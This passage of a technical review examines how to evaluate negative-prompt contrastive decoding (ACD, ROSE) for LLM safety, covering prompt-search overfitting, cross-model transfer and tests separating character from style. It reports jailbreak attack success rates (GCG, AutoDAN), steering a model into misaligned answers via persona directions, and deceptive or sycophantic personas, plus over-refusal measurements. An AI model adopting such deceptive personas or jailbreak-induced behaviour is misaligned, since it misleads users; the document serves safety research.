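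No published study appears to have measured these effects in a search over negative prompts. The evidence comes from searches for ordinary instructions and from tests of finished methods such as ACD and ROSE.

### Choosing the luckiest wording

Suppose a developer tests eight negative prompts that all have a true harmless rate of 85%, each on a separate set of 100 requests. The standard error of each score is

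√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points.

The highest of eight independent scores lies on average about 1.42 standard errors above the true rate. The winning prompt should therefore score about 90%, five points above its true rate. If ordinary decoding has a harmless rate of 82%, the developer would report a gain of eight points when the real gain is three.

In this example the choice does no harm, because all eight prompts work equally well. If the prompts do differ, the winner will usually be better than average, but part of its lead will still be due to luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model the real share of the lead as s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread of the prompts' true scores and e is the random error not shared between prompts. With a true spread of 2 points and an error of 3.6, only about a quarter of the winner's lead over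 the average prompt would be real.

Developers normally run every prompt on the same requests, which shrinks the problem. If the set happens to contain easy requests, all eight scores rise together and no prompt gains an advantage. A prompt can get lucky only on requests where the prompts' results differ. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, the expected overstatement is

1.42 × 3.6 × √(1 − ρ) points.

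Two unrelated prompts with harmless rates of 85% would get different verdicts on about 25% of requests. If two prompts with that rate differ on only about 6%, their correlation ρ is 0.75 and the overstatement falls from 5 points to 2.5. Searching among close paraphrases therefore carries less risk of overfitting than searching among prompts written from scratch.

Tuning the contrast strength α at the same time makes the problem worse. Eight wordings at five values of α make 40 combinations, and the best of 40 independent scores lies about 2.16 standard errors above the true rate, or 7.7 points here. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring values of α produce similar replies. Even so, a developer who tuned both but reports trying only eight prompts understates the search. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count decoding choices among the things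 a search selects.

Experiments with ordinary instructions show how large the overstatement can get. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions, and then tested the result on 600 fresh questions. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the fresh questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also ran GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, starting from a prompt it had already improved. With 16 selection questions, the apparent gain was 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

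Choosing a prompt once from a short list is less risky than reusing the same questions for many rounds. Zhang and colleagues tested eleven models on maths and law questions. On average, the winning prompt scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher when they chose and scored it on the same questions than when they chose it on half the questions and scored it on the other half. Their main estimate of the overstatement is larger, at 1 to 3 points, but it compares the winner with a nearly equal mix of all the shortlisted prompts, so some of that gap may come from the winner being better.

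Searching for the best prompt can overfit the benchmark. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that researchers need separate test data because they used the questions to select the prompt, even though the model learned nothing from them. An optimiser that reads the questions can overfit more by writing hints about them into the prompt. In Mitra and Mahmud (2026), *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser saw the test questions and 73.4% when it did not.

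### What ACD's benchmarks cover

ACD is a useful test case because its prompts come from an automated search. Luck is unlikely to explain its eight-point lead over the handwritten negative prompt, because Zhao and colleagues did not train the prompts on benchmark questions and the lead is an average over 500 requests and seven models. Even if all seven models had failed on the same requests, a score near 92% would have a standard error of only about 1.2 points. However, they did compare values of α on three of the five benchmarks, and the value they used, 0.5, was one of the two they recommended afterwards, so the choice of α could have raised the scores slightly.

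They also checked whether the prompts depended on which model had written the training responses. The table gives average harmless rates on three benchmarks.

| Source of training responses | ACD on Llama-2-uncensored | ACD on Llama-3-uncensored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored | 94.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-uncensored | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 94.3% | 97.0% |

The source of the responses made little difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the prompts capture a general tendency to refuse or comply rather than the wording of particular responses. This is plausible, but the test changed only the responses, so it doesn't show what would happen with a different kind of request.

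The main test used only harmful requests, from AdvBench, Malicious Instruct, HarmfulQA, DangerousQA and Beaver Test. Even within this narrow range, ACD's lead over the handwritten prompt varied from 12.6 points on DangerousQA to 4.5 on Beaver Test. About two-thirds of the Beaver Test lead came from one model, Bloom-7B.

ChatGPT judged the replies, and its instructions counted refusing a harmful request as harmless. It had also labelled the training responses, so the test used the same judge as training and measured the behaviour that training had rewarded.

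The results are good evidence that ACD makes models refuse many harmful requests, but much weaker evidence that it removes a bad character, who might also lie, flatter or give careless advice in reply to harmless questions. The closest test of this used 100 TruthfulQA questions, which check whether models repeat common misconceptions. With ACD, the share of truthful answers fell from 47% to 45% for Guanaco-7B and stayed at 53% for Llama-2-uncensored and 56% for Llama-3-uncensored, although both Llama models had become much safer on harmful requests. However, ACD's negative prompt started from a description that called the assistant harmful but did not call it dishonest, so there was little reason to expect ACD to improve truthfulness.

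### ROSE on newer models

In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ROSE on four models, mostly with benchmarks that Zhong and colleagues had not used. They kept the original ROSE prompts, so their study also shows how a negative prompt tested on 2023 models works on later ones.

Each cell in the table gives three percentages, for ordinary decoding, a safe system prompt alone, and ROSE, in that order. The HarmBench figures are refusal rates on 200 harmful requests. The other figures are accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which in BBQ test for social stereotypes.

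| Model | HarmBench | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 67.5, 90.0, 82.5 | 48.7, 50.4, 56.1 | 86.7, 76.8, 67.7 | 55.6, 52.1, 52.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 98.5, 100, 99.0 | 31.5, 32.3, 34.8 | 46.1, 42.1, 42.2 | 23.7, 22.0, 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.5, 97.5, 83.0 | 30.7, 36.1, 44.8 | 83.7, 73.9, 68.6 | 45.4, 28.4, 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.0, 97.5, 70.0 | 41.1, 43.3, 53.1 | 94.8, 92.4, 86.7 | 63.8, 55.7, 48.8 |

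ROSE made Mistral refuse more harmful requests than ordinary decoding did, but made both Llama 3.1 models refuse fewer. All four models refused fewer with ROSE than with the safe prompt alone. The safe prompt and ROSE's positive prompt both come from Llama 2, so subtracting the bad assistant seems to have undone part of the positive prompt's effect. This happens when a model refuses the unwanted role. Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe replies are especially hard to get from Llama 3.

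The way they measured refusal makes this less certain. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of a list of phrases, including "I apologize", "illegal" and "I must". A safe reply that used none of these phrases would count as a failure, and a harmful reply with a warning attached could count as a refusal. Subtraction may change how often a model uses such phrases without making its replies more or less safe. The methods might have ranked differently if they had judged each reply as a whole.

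ROSE did better against adversarial attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of GCG, which adds computer-generated strings to requests, from 58% to 14%. Against AutoDAN, which writes more natural-looking jailbreaks, the rate fell from 71% to 21.5%. As with PromptCD, the adversarial text may have helped evoke the bad character. The safe prompt alone worked better than ROSE against GCG (5.5%) but worse against AutoDAN (52.5%).

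The TruthfulQA results better support the idea that the character matters. ROSE raised accuracy on all four models, by 2.5 to 9.8 points over the safe prompt alone. Its negative prompt describes a dishonest assistant, so the gain looks like a benefit beyond refusal. But the study did not include a placebo prompt, so the gain could also come from the subtraction itself.

ROSE also lowered accuracy on MMLU for every model, although the safe prompt alone explains most of the loss. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing both with the safe prompt alone and with ROSE. Subtraction made a clear difference only on the 70B model, where it lowered accuracy by a further 6.9 points. On BBQ, it lowered the scores of three of the models by another 5 to 9 points. The quality of open-ended answers, scored out of 10 on MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 7.2 on Mistral and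 from 9.0 to 8.3 on the 70B model, but rose from 7.5 to 7.8 on Llama-3.1-8B.

On Mistral, ROSE raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 9% to 12%, compared with 23% for the safe prompt alone. Si and colleagues conclude that it avoids excessive refusal. However, ROSE took 19.3 seconds per reply on Llama-2-7B-chat instead of 8.6.

They also tested DoLa, which contrasts a model's later layers with its earlier ones and needs no negative prompt. It changed HarmBench refusals by −1 to 4.5 points and never lowered MMLU accuracy. They conclude that decoding methods overall bring modest, consistent safety gains with few side effects, but this describes DoLa much better than ROSE.

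### Moving a prompt to another model or task

Work from 2025 and 2026 on ordinary prompts suggests that ROSE's uneven results are not unusual. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles and tested seven of them on other models. The optimised prompt did better than the starting prompt in 31 of the 49 pairings and worse in 16. The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but hurt five of the seven others. A prompt optimised for Jev 1.13, a much weaker puzzle solver, helped all seven.

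Other studies found similar variation. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), an optimised prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on a geometry task from 62.5% to 97.0%. The same prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 72.5% to 75.5% and GPT-4.1's from 43.0% to 52.0%. On another task, it lowered GPT-4.1's score. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts optimised for Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B.

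Prompts can also transfer well between models. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) moved prompts from three older vision-language models to Qwen3.5-4B, where they scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a prompt that a competing method had optimised directly for that model. Optimising on Qwen3.5-4B with the paper's own method still gave the best result.

An optimised prompt can transfer less well to a new task than to a new model. Lesort and colleagues had three models whose puzzle scores had improved play up to ten moves against a strong chess program. The optimised prompts did not significantly improve the average quality of their moves. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) found that prompts transferred best when they had been optimised on complex tasks, which taught general skills such as recovering from navigation errors. Rules learned from a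 door-opening task were of little use on other tasks.

Negative prompts may transfer less reliably than these, because models differ in how readily they play an unwanted character. The vectors in a soft prompt also fit only one model's internal representation of words, so Zhao and colleagues trained a new pair for each model.

### A sound search

A sound search uses separate requests for selection and testing. The developer chooses the wording and α on the selection set, and runs the test set only after both are final. The test set also has to be large enough. If two prompts get different verdicts on about 6% of requests, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points with 100 requests and 1.3 with 400. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from reported gains, but left individual estimates off by about 6 points.

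The test should also include behaviours that were not used in the search. If the developer selected a prompt on requests for dangerous instructions, the test could check for flattery, deception or careless medical advice. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) did something similar with topics, testing its final prompt on 500 tasks from 254 topics that the search had not used. The new prompt did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. A negative prompt meant for several models should also be tested on a model left out of the search.

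A second judge should score the final replies. If ChatGPT scored replies during the search, another model or human raters could score the test replies without knowing which prompt produced each one. Where the two judges disagree, reading a sample of replies would show whether the prompt made them safer or only added phrases that the first judge scores highly.

The developer should publish the selection and test scores for every wording and α tried, including the failures and any placebo or null prompts. Readers could then see how wide the search was and how much of the winner's lead remained on new requests. Results for individual requests are also useful, because two negative prompts with the same harmless rate could fail on different requests. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's tests, on 49 legal questions, a new prompt produced only one more correct answer overall, but 13 answers changed between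 right and wrong.

Both sets also need harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones, so that a prompt can't score well by making the model refuse everything. The developer can set a limit before the search, such as a rise of at most two points in needless refusals, and reject any prompt that exceeds it.

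## How to tell a prompt that captures the character from one that shifts style

A negative prompt can keep working with new requests, judges and models, but for the wrong reason. Suppose a prompt describes a rude liar, and subtracting it makes a model deceive people less often. The subtraction may have weakened the tendency to deceive, or only a brash, overconfident manner that tends to accompany deception in this model. In the second case, it would not prevent courteous lies.

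A negative prompt captures a character if it changes behaviours that it does not name, across topics and tones. For example, if a prompt describing an assistant that lies to customers about prices captures a deceptive character, a model given that prompt should also invent sources and hide its own mistakes more often, in both formal and casual replies. Subtracting the prompt during decoding should make those behaviours rarer. A prompt that only shifts style changes register, length or typical words, but not the model's conduct.

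Some prompts neither capture the character nor merely shift style. For example, a prompt might reduce lies about prices, whatever their tone, but not other kinds of deception. What counts as style also depends on the character. Rudeness is a matter of style if the unwanted character is dishonest, but it is the conduct the developer wants to remove if the character is impolite.

### Running the negative prompt alone

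The simplest test is to let the model answer under the negative prompt, with no subtraction, and compare its replies with its ordinary ones. This shows whether the prompt changes what the model does or only how it sounds. The replies are hard to score, because a judge who reads an insulting reply may mark it as dishonest too.

In *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues score character and quality separately. They wanted to edit a model's weights so that it could no longer take on an unwanted persona, but their scoring would also work for decoding. For each of five personas, they wrote a card that defines the behaviour and lists features that must not decide the score.

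| Persona | Not enough to count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Reasonable agreement, politeness, enthusiasm |
| Hallucinating | Explicit estimates or hypotheses, creative writing |
| Impolite | Brevity, technical language, disagreement |
| Apathetic | Calm, concise or neutral wording |
| Evil | Dark fiction, factual accounts of crime, refusals |

A judge model reads the card, the question and the reply, and scores the persona from 0 (no sign of it) to 4 (it dominates the reply). It is told to ignore fluency, relevance, completeness and factual correctness. In a separate request, the same model scores the reply's quality on a similar scale and ignores the persona.

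The quality score identifies replies that have lost the persona only because they are incoherent. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, two existing editing methods scored 73.7 and 75.0 out of 100 for removing the impolite persona, but their quality scores were 1.1 and 1.0. Only 19 and 3 of their 250 replies made enough sense for the judge to score the persona. Subtracting too strongly during decoding can also make text incoherent, so tests of decoding need this check too.

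The two scores are not fully independent, though. When Li and colleagues removed the impolite persona from Llama-3.1-8B with their own method, the quality score rose from 74.1 to 93.2. Either the rude replies were less complete, or the judge marked them down for rudeness despite its instructions.

A cautious tone can also be mistaken for honesty. One of the training examples that the automatic filter accepted as "epistemically honest" opens with a caveat about winter weather and then recommends driving north from Amarillo, Texas, on Interstate 25, which does not enter Texas. Neither judge checks facts, so a prompt that only makes a model sound careful could appear to make it honest. A better test for deception is to ask questions with known answers and check whether the model gives false answers to questions it answers correctly under its ordinary prompt.

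Even with good scoring, a character that is vivid when the model writes alone may have less effect during decoding, where both runs shape the reply.

### Controls matched for tone and length

If a rude, deceptive prompt works well, the developer can instead subtract a prompt that is equally rude and long but describes an honest assistant. Any benefit that remains cannot come from removing deception.

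It is hard to write two prompts that differ only in the intended trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with a request to text a friend about the quarter. The pair is meant to isolate formality, but it also changes the genre, the audience and probably the length.

A language model that rewrites a prompt to sound ruder may also shorten it or simplify its vocabulary, so the developer should measure the length and vocabulary of the finished prompts instead of assuming that they match.

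*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* uses a nearly matched pair of prompts. The negative prompt leaves out a character's immoral fields and adds padding, presumably to make up for the lost length.

A fuller version varies conduct and tone independently. Suppose a model gives deceptive answers to 40% of test questions when no negative prompt is used. The developer writes four negative prompts of equal length and subtracts each in turn. The invented results below show the rate of deceptive answers with each prompt.

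| Character in the negative prompt | Rude | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 18% | 22% |
| Honest | 33% | 37% |

The deceptive and rude prompt lowers the rate by 22 points. Changing its character from deceptive to honest, with the tone held constant, raises the rate by 15 points in both columns. Changing its tone from rude to polite, with the character held constant, raises the rate by 4 points in both rows. Subtracting the honest and polite prompt still lowers the rate from 40% to 37%. The fall therefore splits into 15 points for character, 4 for style and 3 for contrast itself:

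40 − 18 = 15 + 4 + 3.

The split is this clean because the effects are additive. Suppose the deceptive and rude prompt had instead lowered the rate to 10%. The total fall would be 30 points, but character, style and contrast would still account for only 22 of them. The other 8 would be an interaction, meaning that deception and rudeness together lower the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because the model is better at playing a hostile liar than a courteous one. A single figure for "the effect of character" would then mislead, because the effect would be 15 points with a polite prompt and 23 with a rude one.

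An interaction can also come from the choice of scale. In the original table, rudeness lowers the rate of deceptive answers by 4 percentage points in both rows, but it lowers the odds by 22% when the character is deceptive and by 16% when the character is honest. Token scores behave more like odds than like percentages, so an interaction of a few percentage points is weak evidence about how a model represents a character.

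The honest prompt is not neutral either. Subtracting an honest character may push the model towards deception, which would make the character effect look larger and the effect of contrast look smaller. A fifth prompt with the same polite tone and length, but nothing about honesty, helps separate these effects. If the rate with this prompt were 32%, contrast would account for 8 points of the original fall and subtracting the deceptive character for 10. The remaining 5 points of the 15-point gap would be harm from subtracting the honest character.

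The tone of the positive prompt matters too. If it is polite, a rude negative prompt adds a difference in politeness between the two prompts, which a polite negative prompt would mostly avoid.

The test needs a fairly large number of questions. With 500 per prompt, and treating the four results as independent, the standard error is about 2 points for the character and style effects and 4 for the interaction. The 15-point effect would be clear, the 4-point effect borderline, and an 8-point interaction borderline at best. Each cell also needs several wordings, because two polite-liar prompts may differ in ways unrelated to politeness.

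### Reading one reply under two prompts

A developer can also check which tokens subtraction penalises. They run the model on a finished reply twice, once with the positive prompt and once with the negative one, and record how likely each token is in each run. The reply is the same both times, so any difference comes from the prompts. Subtraction most heavily penalises the tokens whose likelihood rises most under the negative prompt.

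In the invented reply "Look, this fund can't lose money," one negative prompt might make "Look" far more likely and barely affect "can't", which suggests that subtracting it would mainly remove a chatty manner. Subtracting a prompt that makes "can't" more likely than "can", with little effect on "Look", would work against the false promise.

A list of the most penalised tokens can mislead. It may be full of slang even when the prompt captures deception well, because slang and insults stand out while deception often depends on ordinary words such as "not" or "safe". Bi and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their study of factual answers by looking only at the first token that distinguishes two competing answers. In one case, a false statement that a television writer was Bulgarian, together with a prompt to rely on it, moved "Bulgaria" from 186th place among the candidate tokens to first.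 The same approach would work for honest and deceptive answers to one question if the first token where they differ is easy to identify.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, published in July, reads one reply under two prompts to study the model's hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token before it produces scores. The procedure, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has three steps:

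1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt that names no speaker.
2. It then reads that answer under two other system prompts. One describes, for example, a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other a writer who is careful and helpful. A program checks that the tokens of the answer are identical in both runs.
3. Nadaf averages the hidden states over the answer in each run and subtracts one average from the other.

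Nadaf controls for length by using equally long descriptions in each pair, and also records the average difference in length between the full prompts. The control only reduces the problem, because the runs still differ in the words that come before the answer.

Nadaf warns that "a difference in conditioning is not a difference in behavior". A model's hidden states may reflect a reckless writer while its answer is still careful. Token scores are closer to behaviour than hidden states are, because the program uses the scores to choose words. But even a large penalty on one word doesn't change behaviour if that word was never going to be chosen, or if its replacement means the same thing.

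Comparing whole replies gives a better idea of conduct. For each of 195 test prompts, Nadaf collected one reply that a judge rated as misaligned and one that it rated as aligned, and computed

log p(misaligned reply) − log p(aligned reply).

These are sums over tokens, so the two replies are chosen to have similar lengths. Both also come from the same pool of fine-tuned models, since otherwise the measure could reflect one model's writing style. A developer could use pairs of deceptive and honest replies to check whether a negative prompt raises this margin in both formal and casual text.

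Fixed replies have another limit. After Li and colleagues applied one editing method to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of tokens on which its predictions matched its old impolite answers fell from 97.9% to 80.0%, but its score for removing the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. The model had become less likely to repeat its old rude sentences but was writing new ones. Subtraction could likewise penalise every deceptive reply in a test set, and the model could still deceive in other words.

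### Behaviours the prompt does not name

To test whether a negative prompt captures the character, the developer lists several behaviours expected of the character, names only some of them in the prompt, and measures the rest. If the prompt mentions lying about prices, the test might cover invented references and concealed mistakes. As with any held-out evaluation, the developer should choose these behaviours before seeing results.

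Tone has to vary as well, or the test may detect a style that all the behaviours share. For example, invented references and false prices could both come with the same confident sales talk. Li and colleagues test each persona on 50 new questions with five new pairs of instructions. They ask for instructions in different registers, such as a terse order, a role and a policy statement. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses 50 held-out prompts, some of which change the topic or genre.

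Nadaf provides some of the strongest evidence that a character can spread to unnamed behaviour. Nadaf contrasted reckless and careful writers across medicine, finance, sport and code, then added the resulting directions to the original model's hidden states while it answered broader questions. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of replies remained coherent. A random direction of the same size produced no misaligned answers. This links the difference in hidden states to behaviour, but only in one 14-billion-parameter model. The experiment also added a character to hidden states, and subtracting token scores may not reverse that.

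Subtraction may reduce harmful behaviour only because it makes the model refuse more often, in which case every harmful behaviour becomes rarer, whether or not the negative prompt names it. The test therefore needs questions that call for a full answer, such as a customer asking about a product's weaknesses. These questions distinguish an honest model, which would describe the weaknesses, from one that has only become more reluctant to answer.

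A bad result is harder to interpret. The prompt may have shifted only style, it may have changed only the named conduct, or the model may lack a general deceptive character that links lying about prices with hiding mistakes. Checking the named behaviour in several tones distinguishes the first possibility from the other two.

### Character and style inside the model

All these tests assume that a model can change its behavior without changing its style. Nadaf tested this assumption by building style contrasts the same way as persona contrasts, from 12 pairs of registers such as formal and casual or terse and florid. An earlier version used only one pair, formal and casual, in every subject area, which made style look artificially uniform. That is a good reason to use several style controls in a two-by-two test too.

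Each set of contrasts gives a small group of directions in the model's hidden states. To compare two groups, Nadaf uses

overlap = (1/k) Σ cos²θ(i),

where k is the number of directions in each group and θ(i) are the angles between the groups. The overlap is 1 if they span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. Persona and style had an overlap of 0.182, and persona and topic 0.097, while random groups would have about 0.0016. About 82% of the persona group therefore lay outside the style group, but the part inside was far larger than chance would produce. A reckless writer also writes somewhat differently. The exact share depends on the descriptions that Nadaf chose, and other descriptions could give a different figure.

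*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, March 2026) seems to show a closer connection. The researchers studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three heads in one layer contributed most to all six personas tested, and Llama-3.1-8B had a similar set of three. Three of the personas were safety-related (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) and three concerned personality (humorous, passionate and a helpless "loser"). The researchers call these heads style modulation heads.

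In Qwen, zeroing the output of these heads and of similar ones in two other layers sharply reduced the personas, even when they were requested in the system prompt. Zeroing random heads did not. Coherence and scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, stayed stable.

These results are compatible with Nadaf's, because three heads can carry many different directions, so evil and humour can share those heads without evil being a style. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses are "not just stylistic artifacts", since amplifying harmful personas through these heads sometimes hurt knowledge and instruction-following more than intervening elsewhere did. That argument is indirect, and a more telling comparison would hold conduct constant and check whether the heads respond as strongly to a formal and a casual version of the same honest assistant. Larger models also had such heads in several layers,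 so having only three may be specific to small models.

Style may be easier to shift than conduct. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) covers methods that add a direction to hidden states. Formal tone, informal tone and bullet points were among the ten traits steered most effectively on both models tested, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the ten steered least effectively. All of these are traits of style or format, so the results don't compare style with conduct. They do suggest that a negative prompt with a distinctive overall tone will have a large effect on style, whether or not the developer wants one.

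Two prompts can produce similar results while evoking different things. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Their average effects were similar, and no prompt type was consistently best, but the cosine similarity between the vectors ranged from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86. Likewise, two negative prompts could reduce deception equally on one benchmark, one because it evokes the character and the other because it evokes a tone, but give different results when the tone of the requests changes.

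### Side effects on formality, length and vocabulary

The remaining test measures what else changes in the finished replies. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and tracked four properties with fixed formulas: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They put each property on a scale from 0 to 1, so that every text becomes a point in four dimensions and every rewrite a movement between two points. Their measure of side effects is

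movement at right angles to the request / total movement.

Suppose a user asks only for a harder text, and the rewrite gains 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the side effect is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

Side effects were large in every model family. Across 2,048 requests, the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median side effect of 0.718. When users asked for harder text without mentioning formality, models tended to make the text more formal too. The median error was 0.535 for requests that went against this tendency, such as requests for harder but less formal text, and 0.404 for requests that matched it. More detailed instructions, including instructions to change nothing else, did not solve the problem.

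A developer could compare ordinary replies with contrasted ones on the same four properties. The formula would need a fifth dimension for conduct, because otherwise every change would count as a side effect. Reporting the change in each property next to the change in deception is simpler and easier to read.

A change in these properties does not prove that a prompt captured only style. An honest answer about an investment may need extra sentences to explain the risks, so removing deception can itself lengthen replies. The two-by-two test helps to separate these cases. If subtracting the honest prompts lengthens replies as much as subtracting the deceptive ones, the extra length has little to do with removing deception.

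Side effects can also be small because the model left the text unchanged. In a simpler test with two properties, Chang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B had copied the original text in 13.2% of cases. The four formulas also would not detect sarcasm or flattery, which a reader would notice at once.

Knowledge tests can't replace reading the replies, because they can miss incoherent text. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened each persona, MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent.

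### Which tests researchers have applied to decoding

Zhong and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all ran the negative prompt alone, but they scored the replies for harm, accuracy or similarity to a reference answer. Those scores don't show how much of the change was in tone.

Controls matched for tone are rarer. Morabito and colleagues used opposite and gibberish descriptions to test whether a prompt's content matters, but an opposite description changes tone as well as conduct, and gibberish has no comparable tone. ROSE's main prompt also mixes tone and conduct, because it lists disrespect next to dishonesty. None of the tests of ROSE, ACD and PromptCD varies conduct and tone separately, as the two-by-two example does, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gains. The role-playing study with the padded profile has the best-matched prompts, but it used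 them to strengthen immoral characters.

There is little evidence on whether a negative prompt reduces behaviours it doesn't name, and what exists is not encouraging. ACD, whose negative prompt did not start from a dishonest character, failed to raise truthfulness. This counts against the idea that ACD removes a broadly bad character, although a model can repeat a common misconception without playing a deceptive character.

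Dong and colleagues report a more positive result, although they amplified a wanted persona instead of removing an unwanted one. They added statements about a persona to the system prompt and measured how far the model's answers moved on questions about personality, politics, ethics and risk. With one statement, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.60 to 0.83 across five models without contrast, and from 0.73 to 0.91 with contrast at β = 2. The models did more than repeat a sentence from the prompt, but the statements and questions concerned the same traits, so the effect extended only slightly beyond what the prompt named. The weak student they simulated also behaved differently, getting more sums wrong, but the prompt had named that weakness.

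The closest work on fixed texts is the token tracing by Bi and colleagues, but it covers reliance on a supplied document rather than character. Nadaf's method has the right controls but reads hidden states.

Researchers have studied changes in style mainly where they wanted them. Dong and colleagues asked models to write like people aged 6 to 25 and compared the reading level of the text with the target. Contrast at β = 2 reduced the gap on all five models, for example from 3.36 to 1.78 school grades on Qwen-2.5-14B. This shows that persona contrast can clearly change style, but not how much it changes style when the goal is honesty or safety. Tests of safety methods have mostly reported perplexity, knowledge scores and general quality.

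Comparing negative prompts on the same fixed replies would probably be the easiest test to add. The decoding program already computes both sets of scores at every step, so a developer would only need to save them.
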